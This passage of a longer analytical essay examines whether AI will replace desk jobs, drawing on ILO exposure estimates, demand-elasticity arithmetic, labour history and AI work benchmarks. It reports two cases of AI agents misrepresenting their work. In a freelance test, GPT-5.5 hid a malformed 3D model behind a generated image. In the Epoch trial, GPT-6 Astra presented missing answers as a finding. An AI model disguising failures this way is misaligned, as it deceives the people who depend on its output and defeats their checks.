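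In 2017 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published estimates of how easily computers could take over each occupation, based on the opinions of machine-learning experts. The experts assumed that computers would remain unable to do most creative, social and non-routine mental work. The ILO's research brief notes that they underestimated generative AI, and newer indexes rate writing, analysis and reasoning as highly exposed. The list of tasks thought to require human input is much shorter now than it was in 2017, and it could shrink again. But Frey and Osborne's estimates also show that an occupation can be rated easy to automate for years without disappearing.

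People may lose their jobs even if AI cannot do their tasks. The brief gives the example of typewriter mechanics, who cleaned typebars and repaired ribbon mechanisms. Their work disappeared because offices replaced typewriters with computers, not because anyone built a robot to do it. Similarly, someone who explains a confusing form to customers could lose that job if AI makes the form unnecessary.

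The trade unionists in Florence object instead that the ILO asked workers and experts what AI can do, while the people who decide on hiring and redundancies may believe something else. EUI staff could lose their jobs because a manager overestimates AI, even if it then does the work badly. A manager who distrusts AI must also sometimes keep people whose tasks it could do well, and the index can't account for either mistake.

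The argument that jobs will change rather than disappear is therefore strong for gradients 1 and 2, where people still do most of the work, and weak for gradient 4, which the ILO defines by little variation between tasks. Gradient 3, which includes accountants and software developers, is the hardest to judge because their future depends largely on whether AI improves at the tasks it still does badly.

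### The ILO's replies

The ILO has answered much of this criticism in its own publications. The February 2026 research brief says that exposure scores should not be used "to forecast job losses". It calls them early warning indicators and recommends that governments read them together with data on employment, wages and the use of AI at work. It explains that the scores describe existing tasks and do not account for whether automation would be profitable. An employer may have no reason to automate a task if wages are low and the software is expensive.

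The brief also argues that exposure scores miss a source of new jobs. When automation lowers costs, prices can fall and customers can buy more, which in the past has helped employment grow even as machines took over tasks. This is a good reason not to read "25 per cent exposed" as "25 per cent unemployed". The ILO describes its figures as an upper threshold, reached only if every employer adopted AI fully. Poor infrastructure, missing skills and cost all hinder adoption.

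These replies also weaken the ILO's own forecast, because if exposure scores can't predict job losses, they can't predict that jobs will survive either. The claim that jobs will most likely be transformed then depends on the historical record and the researchers' judgement, which may be sound but which the 52,558 ratings did not test. The upper threshold is also not a firm limit, since it holds only for the AI and task lists of 2025. The brief acknowledges that employers could automate a task with low exposure by reorganising the work around it.

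The index doesn't indicate whether transformation would take three years or thirty. AI could easily change a job at first and later do so much of it that the employer stops hiring. Musk's clip gives no date either, which is one reason the two sides can seem to contradict each other when they may be describing different years.

A job that changes may also get worse. When the index came out, its researchers warned that partial automation could leave clerical workers with fewer responsibilities, stagnant wages and less security, according to UN News. A payroll clerk who once ran the payroll and now only approves what AI has prepared still has a job, so the case would count in favor of the ILO's forecast.

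### What the ILO wants governments to do

Gilbert Houngbo, the ILO's director-general, set out the organisation's position in an interview published two days before the Musk clip returned to the news. In Skai.gr's *Γενικός Διευθυντής της Διεθνούς Οργάνωσης Εργασίας* (2026), he said AI would shape the future of work, and the question now was whether people could shape AI to promote social justice and decent work. He called for protection of workers' rights, investment in skills and stronger social protection, such as unemployment benefits and pensions. Above all, he wants governments, employers and workers to manage the change together through what the ILO calls social dialogue, which includes collective bargaining and formal consultation.

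The ILO can also set labour standards. In 2026 its annual conference adopted Convention No. 193, the first international standard for decent work in the platform economy. The convention seeks to give platform workers, including people who find work through apps, basic rights whatever their employment status. Houngbo presents it as proof that governments can regulate technological change. It partly supports his claim, but it binds only countries that ratify it and doesn't cover an office clerk whose employer installs an AI agent.

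In Southeast Asia, the ILO wants labour ministries to help write AI policy, which now mostly promotes skills and adoption. It recommends retraining, better employment services and income security for workers whose jobs are at risk, especially women and young people. It also wants governments to help small firms adopt AI, so that large companies don't keep most of the gains.

These policies suit the future the ILO expects, because employers have much more reason to negotiate over how a job will change if they still need someone to do it. The ILO exists to bring governments, employers and unions together, so its methods would also matter most if jobs change rather than disappear. This gives the ILO an interest in its forecast, just as selling AI gives Musk an interest in his, but that doesn't make either forecast wrong.

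Some of the proposals would be useful whether jobs change or disappear. Income security helps a clerk whose job has disappeared at least as much as one who is retraining. The value of retraining depends more on which happens, because retrained workers need jobs to move into. The ILO's research brief maps occupations by the skills they share and finds that those highly exposed to AI cluster together, with manual, care and craft jobs at the edge of the map. Accountants who lose their jobs would naturally look for work in auditing or compliance, where AI may be doing the same tasks and other former accountants are also applying. Amodei gave a similar reason for expecting this wave of automation to be harder to escape than earlier ones.

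## When cheaper desk work creates more of it

A third position rests on a point the ILO makes only briefly, that lower prices can bring in more customers. Its supporters accept that AI will take over many tasks, but they expect employers to need more people for the tasks AI can't do. On this view, an occupation could lose half its tasks and still grow. For example, if companies began to buy more audits, accountants who have to look for work in auditing would have less to fear.

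Economists often call this idea the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that using a resource more efficiently can increase the total amount people use. Imas gives the standard example in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* As steam engines needed less coal for the same work, so many new uses of coal became worthwhile that total consumption rose sharply. The third position applies this reasoning to hours of office work.

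### Huang, McCrory and Berger

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI runs on. At an event for start-up founders in July 2026, he called the story of AI destroying jobs "exactly backwards". He argues that a job's purpose involves many tasks and remains when AI takes over some of them. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks, not jobs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that his example is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. But the number of practising radiologists grew by about 12 per cent between 2010 and 2022. Huang's explanation is that hospitals have a long backlog of patients, so if they get through scans faster they can admit more people, and then they need more nurses and radiologists.

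Radiology shows that Hinton's deadline was wrong, but it is weaker evidence that AI created jobs, because half of those twelve years had passed before he spoke. Huang's point about purpose also doesn't address how many people that purpose requires. According to IANS's *AI will not wipe out jobs* (2026), he repeated the point in September and called the idea that all jobs would go "just nonsense".

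Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, made a more careful case in an essay on X in July 2026. He wrote that AI so far looks like "a skill-biased, labor-augmenting technology", meaning it makes workers more productive, and skilled workers most of all (quoted in The AI Daily Brief's *Why AI Hasn't Increased Unemployment, According to Anthropic*, 2026). His evidence comes from how people use Claude. Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any occupation in the US Labor Department's catalogue, and people who know their field get better results and recover more often from its mistakes. People also have more success after six months of use. McCrory reasoned that this wouldn't happen "if AI was good enough on its own", according to Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026).

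McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year, but he did not rule it out in the longer term. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*, reports his concerns that employers had become less willing to hire young people in exposed jobs, and that using AI to automate innovation itself could produce something much closer to what his chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears.

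The labour economist Guy Berger wrote *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* on 19 October 2026, three days before the Musk clip returned to the news. He is "reasonably confident (not 100% sure)" that AI won't cause persistent mass unemployment, which he defines as unemployment at least as bad as in 2009–13 that lasts longer. He does expect a great deal of what he calls gross disruption. If a million people lose office jobs and a million others find work elsewhere, the net change is zero, but many of those people will have had a miserable time. Berger thinks the process will take years and probably decades, with sudden changes in particular occupations.

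Berger also complains that long-term forecasts focus too much on what AI could produce and too little on who would want it. Anyone who predicts explosive growth together with mass unemployment should explain what the extra output is for. Musk's partial answer is that machines will eventually satisfy every human want. Berger distrusts confident predictions about the labour market, including his own.

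Huang's argument relies mainly on unmet demand, and McCrory's on AI's need for skilled people. An occupation needs both in order to grow. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) sets out the two conditions formally: customers must buy much more when the price falls, and technology must be a poor substitute for the workers.

### A firm with 100 accountants

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity customers buy rises when the price falls by one per cent. At an elasticity of 2, a one per cent price cut increases the quantity sold by about two per cent.

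Suppose a firm employs 100 accountants, whose wages make up 60 per cent of its costs, and AI takes over 40 per cent of their hours. Each set of accounts now needs only 60 per cent as much labour, so the firm would need 60 accountants if sales stayed the same. But its costs have fallen by 24 per cent (40 per cent of 60 per cent). If it cuts its price by as much, it will sell more. Writing s for the share of hours AI does, c for labour's share of costs and e for the elasticity, employment is multiplied by

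(1 − s) × (1 − cs)^(−e)

The first part is the labour still needed for each set of accounts, here 0.6. The second is the factor by which sales grow, here 0.76 raised to the power −e. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by 15 per cent and the firm needs 69 accountants, a fall of 31 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, sales rise by 73 per cent and it needs 104, a rise of 4 per cent. The number of accountants stays the same at an elasticity of about 1.86, where sales grow by two-thirds.

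Economists often give the threshold elasticity as 1. That is correct if wages are the only cost, because the price then falls by the same percentage as the hours of work. This firm also pays for rent and software, so its price falls by a smaller percentage than the hours. At an elasticity of exactly 1, it would lose 21 accountants.

The five payroll clerks described earlier would find it harder to keep their jobs, because AI saves 60 per cent of their hours. If wages are again 60 per cent of costs, the price of payroll falls by 36 per cent, and the firm must sell two and a half times as much to keep all five. A single firm might manage that by taking customers from its rivals, whose clerks would lose their jobs instead. Such growth seems unlikely across the whole occupation, since no employer would pay its staff more often just because payroll had become cheaper. Employers would spend the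 savings on something else, which might create jobs in other occupations.

The formula makes three assumptions that favour the workers or at least simplify their position:

- AI is free. If it cost half as much as the wages it replaced, the accountants' price would fall by only 12 per cent. At an elasticity of 2, employment would then fall by 23 per cent instead of rising by 4.
- Savings pass fully into prices. A firm that kept half of them as profit would also cut its price by 12 per cent, with the same result.
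- Wages are fixed. If accountants accepted lower pay, the price could fall further and more of them would keep their jobs.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that when AI takes over a given set of tasks, workers are better off if it is far cheaper than human labor than if it is only slightly cheaper. Slightly cheaper AI takes the same jobs but barely lowers prices.

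Nobody knows the elasticity for most kinds of desk work. Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect the figures, according to AllMind's *The one piece of data that could actually shed light on your*. Until then, any confident claim that cheaper desk work will create more jobs relies on a guess about elasticity.

### When AI does nearly everything

Elasticity matters less as AI does more of the work. The table shows how employment changes, with wages held at 60 per cent of costs.

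| Share of hours AI does | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −31% | +4% | +80% |
| 60% | −50% | −2% | +138% |
| 80% | −72% | −26% | +174% |
| 90% | −85% | −53% | +123% |
| 99% | −98% | −94% | −63% |
| 100% | −100% | −100% | −100% |

Even free AI can't cut the price by more than 60 per cent here, because the other costs remain. Sales therefore have a ceiling, while the labour in each sale shrinks towards nothing. As s approaches 1, employment goes to zero at any elasticity. (The exception is a service with no cost except wages, whose price would also go to zero.)

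In May 2026 Amodei, who had warned of mass job losses a few months earlier, made the demand argument. "If you automate 90% of the job," he said, "then everyone does the 10% of the job", and people become about ten times as productive. For everyone to keep a job, customers must then buy ten times as much. If wages are 60 per cent of costs, the price would fall by 54 per cent, so the price elasticity of demand would have to be almost 3 for sales to grow that much. In June, Lichtenberg reports, Amodei again argued that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

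The last column, where demand is very elastic, may be the most important for judging Musk's claim. Employment rises until AI does about 78 per cent of the hours, then collapses. Musk could therefore still be right later about an exposed occupation where employment is growing now. The collapse could also be sudden. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) finds that employers may automate several tasks at once even when AI improves smoothly, because automating one task changes the return from automating the others.

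Huang and Musk could therefore agree on the elasticity and still make opposite forecasts. They disagree mostly about whether AI will be able to automate a desk job completely, including the last few tasks.

### Cotton workers and telephone operators

American cotton workers benefited from automation for most of a century. After mills began using the power loom in 1814, output per hour rose by nearly 30 times over the nineteenth century. But people bought 100 times as much cotton cloth, according to *AI and Jobs* (Bessen, 2018). These figures imply roughly three times as much work in the mills. Cloth had been too expensive for most people to buy all they wanted, so each fall in price brought in new buyers and new uses, such as curtains.

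Eventually people had nearly all the cloth they wanted. Bessen estimates that the elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, and he finds the same pattern in steel and cars. Looms kept improving, but the improvements now reduced employment. US mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports explain part of that fall.

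Desk work probably includes both stages. Many people with a legal problem can't afford a lawyer, so cheaper legal advice could attract plenty of new customers, but hardly anyone needs more than one tax return a year. But Bessen's model covers only machines that make workers more productive. It explicitly excludes machines that replace workers completely, which he considered rare.

Automation came close to replacing telephone operators completely. In the early twentieth century, operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard, and about 2 per cent of working young American women had this job. Between 1920 and 1940, exchanges serving more than half of the US network switched to mechanical equipment that let callers dial for themselves. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) compared cities before and after the change with similar cities that had not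 yet switched. It found that the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell immediately and permanently by 50 to 80 per cent.

Cheaper calls did not save telephone operators' jobs, because the new equipment had only modest effects on prices and extra calls needed few extra operators. Young women who came of working age after the change were still as likely to have a job, because growth in secretarial and restaurant work made up for the lost posts. But ten years later, women who had already been working as operators were less likely to be in work than similar women elsewhere, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

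Berger's distinction between gross and net disruption fits these results well. The speed of the change is a less close parallel to AI. Each city's operators lost their work abruptly, but the national changeover took nearly a century. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross explain that AT&T, the dominant telephone company, was slow to automate switching because almost everything else in its business depended on how operators worked.

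### What the remaining tasks pay

Economists explain both histories with task-based models, which treat production as a list of tasks that either people or machines can do. The best known is by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. As *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) summarises it, automation has a displacement effect, because machines take tasks from people, and a productivity effect, because higher output raises demand for labour. New tasks in which people have an advantage over machines can also restore demand. Secretarial jobs did this when they absorbed would-be telephone operators, although typing was not new.

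New work accounts for a good deal of employment, but it builds up slowly. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* finds that 18 per cent of US workers between 2011 and 2023 were in jobs introduced since 1970.

The tasks left in an existing job can also become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb assume that one bad step spoils the whole result, like the faulty O-ring seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Their model therefore calculates output by multiplying together the quality of each task. For example, a worker might divide 40 hours equally between five tasks, with quality rising in proportion to time. If AI does two of the tasks equally well, the worker can spend 13 hours and 20 minutes on each of the others instead of eight hours. The quality of each rises by two-thirds, and output is 4.6 times as high. Even if AI did its two tasks only half as well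 as the worker, output would rise by 16 per cent.

In real jobs, extra time rarely improves the work as much as the model assumes, since few letters become two-thirds better when someone spends two-thirds longer on them. But the model does show a problem with adding up exposure scores task by task, which Gans and Goldfarb say overstates displacement when tasks depend on each other. Imas reverses Musk's order, concluding that lorry drivers may be in more danger than management consultants because an employer who automates one central task, driving, can save the whole wage.

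Pay for the remaining tasks also depends on how many people can do them. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, assume that a worker must be able to do every task left in the job. If automation removes the easy tasks, fewer people are qualified for what remains, so pay rises and employment falls. If it removes the difficult ones, more people can do the job, so employment rises and pay falls. For example, many more people could work as estate agents if the only task left were showing people round.

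They compare two American occupations that computers changed between 1980 and 2018.

| | Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| What computers mostly took | Easier tasks, such as basic bookkeeping | Harder tasks, such as checking prices |
| Workers, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Workers, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Typical hourly pay, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
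| Typical hourly pay, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

The number of stock clerks almost tripled as their work was automated, but each job paid 13 per cent less after inflation. The remaining bookkeeping clerks earned 39 per cent more, also after inflation, but nearly a third of the jobs had gone. Autor and Thompson found the same relationship between the difficulty of the tasks removed, pay and employment across 303 occupations. They measured difficulty by the words in task descriptions, treating uncommon words specific to a field as a sign of expertise.

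The loss of bookkeeping jobs has another possible explanation. Autor and Thompson's model assumes an elasticity above 1, but they acknowledge that employment may have fallen because customers wanted little more bookkeeping when it became cheaper. In that case, the clerks would resemble cotton workers in the late twentieth century. Under either explanation, automation was not good for the people who lost their jobs.

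In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI, which could push desk jobs in either direction because it can do both routine tasks and some difficult ones. McCrory's finding that experts get more out of Claude suggests that, for now, many jobs are changing as bookkeeping did, towards fewer but more skilled people. If AI becomes good at the expert tasks, these jobs may instead change as stock clerks' jobs did.

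### Who gets the new tasks?

The biggest weakness of the demand argument is that AI may do the new tasks too. Women who could no longer become telephone operators became typists because a mechanical switchboard couldn't type. An AI agent that takes over bookkeeping may also do whatever new office work the savings pay for. Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" in his January essay, and Anthropic has since warned in a policy paper that AI may become one if its abilities keep advancing.

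In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share of income settles at about 60 per cent if new tasks for people balance automation, and at about 40 per cent if no new tasks appear. The simulation can't show which outcome is more likely, because the strength of new-task creation is one of its inputs.

One reply is that customers and employers may want a person even when AI could do the task. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* points out that companies buy bundles of tasks, some of which are hard to separate. An accountant who signs an audit also takes on the legal risk, and a bank that relies on the audit needs somebody to blame if it is wrong. This is a good reason to expect auditors to keep their jobs, but a much weaker reason to expect their junior staff to, since one person can sign work that AI has prepared.

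Imas expects spending to shift towards services that people buy partly because a human provides them, such as teaching, care and live performance. That shift would help prevent mass unemployment, but much of Musk's claim about desk jobs would still hold.

AI Frontiers goes further and considers machines that are better than people at everything. It argues that people could still sell their labour because the things they buy would become cheaper along with the things they make. But the machines' owners would receive nearly all the income, and workers could live decently on their small share only if necessities became cheap enough.

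Even if people keep an advantage in some new tasks, those tasks have to appear quickly enough. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Tawil divides the debate by how soon AI will do many tasks reliably and how strongly the economy creates new jobs. Amodei is among those who expect capable AI within ten years and fear that demand won't grow fast enough. The history of telephone operators partly supports that fear. Feigenbaum and Gross found that displacement seemed to outweigh job creation in cities that depended heavily on manufacturing and in places where the Great Depression had weakened demand.

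## Can AI do whole desk jobs?

Cheaper desk work can protect jobs only while some of the work still needs a person, so it matters a great deal whether AI can do all of a desk job or only most of it. When Musk spoke to Rogan, the best direct test suggested that AI could finish hardly any commissioned computer work by itself, but a year later it could finish a good deal.

### Freelance projects from start to finish

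The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, built that test mostly from work freelancers had already sold. They call it the Remote Labor Index. Each of its 240 projects consists of a client's brief, the files the freelancer worked from, and the finished product. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few took over 100 hours, which pulls the averages up to 29 hours and $633.

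An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer and produces its own version. Three human evaluators compare the two versions and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's version is at least as good as the freelancer's.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent in October 2025. Nearly half of the AI deliverables were of poor quality and more than a third were incomplete. Some were absurd, such as an eight-second video that should have lasted eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent by July 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Fable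 5's successor, Fable 5.2, reached 41.3 per cent in November, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21 per cent.

Some of the early rise may come from a better setup. For the July tests, the researchers gave each agent a computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second AI agent criticised the work, and the first revised it. An employer could use the same setup, so the gains are real, but 2025 models might have done somewhat better with it too.

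These figures are a rough check on Musk's claim in January 2026 that AI could already do half or more of the jobs that consist of handling information. At that time, no agent had completed even 5 per cent of these projects. The best agent is now fairly close to his figure, at least for this kind of work.

### What 41 per cent means for a worker

The index covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. It includes a lot of graphic design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. It leaves out work that involves dealing with the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. It also leaves out projects that take months to judge or that evaluators can't easily inspect in a web browser, which excludes some programming.

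This selection makes the index a better test of whether AI can do a designer's job than a payroll clerk's, and it could understate or overstate how well AI would do the clerk's. Many of the projects depend on seeing whether a drawing or a video looks right, which AI does badly and a payroll clerk rarely has to do. But the freelancers' briefs already contain everything needed to do the work. A clerk has to deal with colleagues and managers, and finding out what somebody in an office wants can take longer than producing it.

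An automation rate of 41 per cent doesn't mean that 41 per cent of freelancers are redundant. In July the researchers capped spending at $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. Suppose a client tries AI first on every project and pays a freelancer only when the result is unusable. If an attempt costs $50, it pays for itself on projects worth more than $121 ($50 divided by 0.413). If it costs $150, the project must be worth more than $363, and the median project isn't. The client must also be able to recognise bad work. The evaluators in the original study took only 11 minutes on average to judge a project, but they had a professional's version to compare it with.

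The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. AI's few successes in 2025 were mostly in audio editing, logos and advertising images, report writing and interactive charts. If AI does nearly all logos but hardly any floor plans, a logo designer could lose every client without architects being affected.

The rate understates the threat in one respect, because a nearly finished project counts as a failure. If a freelancer needs two hours to repair the AI's version of a 12-hour job, they still lose ten hours of paid work unless the client orders more.

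Mazeika and colleagues share the concern that AI may take over new jobs as they appear, because an AI that could do all remote work would probably have the same general mental skills as people. With a score of 41 per cent, AI is still well short of doing all remote work, and even a perfect score would not show that it could do the kinds of work the test excludes.

### Professional tasks

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers shorter pieces of work in a wider range of occupations. Its tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, in 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. It found that the best models' work was already approaching the experts' in quality.

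That result appeared in the same month as the 2.5 per cent figure. Mazeika and colleagues attribute the contrast to the content of the two tests. GDPval has many tasks common to a wide range of professions, such as writing, web searches and administration, while the Remote Labor Index consists of whole projects. An AI could therefore be nearly as good as an expert at many separate tasks and still fail almost every complete project. The ILO's distinction between tasks and jobs looked very strong in October 2025, but it looks weaker now that the best agent completes two projects in five.

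The newest models also rank differently on the two tests. Fable 5.2 completes about twice as many freelance projects as Opus 5.5, but *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Opus 5.5 is still ahead on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GDPval-AA ranks models by comparing their work with other models' work, so a high rank does not mean an employer could use the work without an expert's corrections.

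Scores also depend on who does the grading. OpenAI's automatic grader agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other. The AI judge that the Center for AI Safety built for its own index did worse. It gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent from human evaluators, though it ranked the models in roughly the right order. AI graders are therefore useful for comparing models, but their scores are a poor guide to how much work a client would accept.

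The research firm SemiAnalysis has a newer test, GDPx, with 206 tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first, despite its weak results in software engineering. They think GDPval was wrong to choose fields by their share of the economy, because AI's impact is so uneven. They chose 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, finance and law. That makes sense for comparing expensive models, but GDPval's approach is better for assessing Musk's claim, because far more people do administrative work than design chips.

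Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gave six AI models 11 tasks from its own employees' work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and marked the results by the standards it applies to staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria. They count this as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

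The mistakes are more informative than the score. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A junior researcher could make the same mistake, but a colleague would probably ask about the missing answers. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgement, such as designing a chart in the institute's style from examples. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart when asked to do this.

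Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time and the institute now partly automates it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that neither of those newer models met the employee standard, nor did four others. Eleven tasks at one research institute are a small sample, but an employer would use the same standard.

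### Two days of a programmer's work

METR measures how long a task AI can complete. It pays skilled people to do over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve showing how an agent's chance of success changes with the time the task takes a person. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, though the agent itself usually finishes much sooner.

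GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and at least 16 hours, or two working days, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the method can't show how much further the autumn's models have gone. The shortage of hard tasks was already a problem in January, when METR (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged set had relatively few that the latest models could not do.

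A horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean AI can do two days of anyone's job. METR gives its human experts self-contained tasks with clear instructions, and compares these experts to a new hire or an outside contractor who knows nothing about the project. An experienced employee would often be faster. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

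Task length may not be the right measure of AI's ability to do most desk work. On the Remote Labor Index, AI's success rate does not fall as projects get longer. The Center for AI Safety found that AI can finish some coding or digital art tasks in minutes that would take a person hours, but can't transcribe a piece of music that a professional could transcribe quickly.

Many clerical jobs also consist of short tasks done over and over. METR points out that a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. The payroll clerk's 12 hours of timesheets are likewise a short task repeated. AI's time horizon has for years been long enough to check a timesheet, so an employer needs to know how often AI gets one wrong.

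### Easy questions, repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, measured this kind of reliability by testing 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. The researchers then arranged the questions in groups of four close variants and required consistent success across the variants and across repeated tries. By that standard, the five averaged 85.8 per cent and the best reached 92.4 per cent. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the best model as GPT-6.2 Astra.

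Given several chances, the top five models could get every group right, but they did not succeed on every attempt. A successful trial is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle an employer's next thousand cases. Consistency also varies much more between models than the leaders' scores suggest, and one model passed only 18.6 per cent of the groups. The tests included smaller, faster models, which an employer might well choose for routine work to save money.

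The questions make the problem look worse than it is in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only those that at least one of five models had got wrong, and only if the failure would look ridiculous. They also tested single answers, without the tools an agent could use to check itself. But an agent in an office takes many steps in a row and can go wrong at any of them.

### A hundred steps in a day

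Suppose an agent closes a company's monthly payroll in 100 steps, each using the result of the one before, so that one uncorrected error makes the final figures wrong. If the agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 37 per cent chance of getting all 100 right (0.99^100). The last column of the table shows the result when a check after each step finds and corrects nine errors in ten.

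| Errors per step | Flawless day, no checks | Flawless day, with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 5% | 74% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 99% |

A check that catches nine in ten of an agent's errors has the same effect as an agent that makes a tenth as many. Checks like this may explain part of the progress on freelance projects, since the Center for AI Safety found that agents overrated their own work and did better when a separate agent criticised it.

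AI doesn't need to be nearly perfect to replace most of a team, provided that its mistakes are easy to find. Suppose, in the same calculation, that the check passes errors to a clerk instead of correcting them, and also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the correct steps. With one error in 100 steps, the clerk receives about three cases a day from each agent. At ten minutes a case, that is half an hour, so one clerk could look after 16 agents in an eight-hour day. Together, the agents would still let through one or two errors a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors do and how many the team used to make.

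The steps in a real job often depend less on each other than in this example. When an agent checks 100 separate timesheets with the same error rate, it gets about 99 of them right, and one employee gets a wrong payslip. The compounding argument is strongest for long chains of dependent steps, such as preparing a set of accounts or writing a large program, and much weaker for the repetitive clerical work that the ILO considers most exposed.

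Errors aren't independent either. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent at the rest. An employer can learn which tasks the agent always fails and keep people on them. But if the AI that checks the agent's work tends to make the same mistakes, it may catch only half the errors. In the payroll example, an error rate of one in 100 steps would then give a 61 per cent chance of a flawless day, instead of 90 per cent.

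Checks also fail when an agent disguises a problem. In one freelance project, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom and deliver a realistic picture of it. Its 3D model was malformed, so the agent used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead. Anyone who looked only at the picture would have approved it. An employer who can't rule out this kind of cheating may need to check everything, which would eliminate much of the saving.

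### What still needs a person

In November, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, wrote that Fable 5.2 was "almost" artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick, 2026). But he noted that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs. Desk jobs involve fewer tasks away from the computer than most jobs do, but they still involve some.

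Visual work is AI's clearest remaining weakness, though probably the one that will fade soonest. It accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Better models may help more than extra reasoning time. Fable 5.2 has better vision than its predecessors, and the index on which it gained so much includes many visual projects. For now, this weakness gives some protection to architects, but not to payroll clerks, who do little visual work.

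Knowledge that colleagues carry in their heads is harder to assess. A clerk may know that one manager always forgets overtime, or that somebody on parental leave has an unusual agreement. None of the main tests measures this kind of knowledge, because their designers put everything relevant in the instructions. Agents lack some of it only because nobody has written it down. Employers could change that by giving agents access to old emails and records of meetings, but they would first have to trust the agents with the contents.

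The Remote Labor Index leaves out most tasks that involve dealing with people, because a test needs the same conditions for every model. Its scores are therefore not evidence that AI fails at those tasks. AI may already explain a payslip as patiently as any clerk. But two managers in a dispute may accept a decision only from someone they know or someone with the authority to make it.

An employer can't discipline an AI agent that pays 300 people the wrong amount, however capable the agent is. But as with audits, one person can answer for a lot of work, so requiring somebody to be accountable does much more to preserve an occupation than to protect the number of jobs in it.

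If AI became reliable enough to also take over the reconciling and the employees' questions in the payroll office, each of the five clerks would have only six hours of work left a week, handling disputes and signing off. One clerk could do the combined 30 hours.

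## How quickly employers put AI to work

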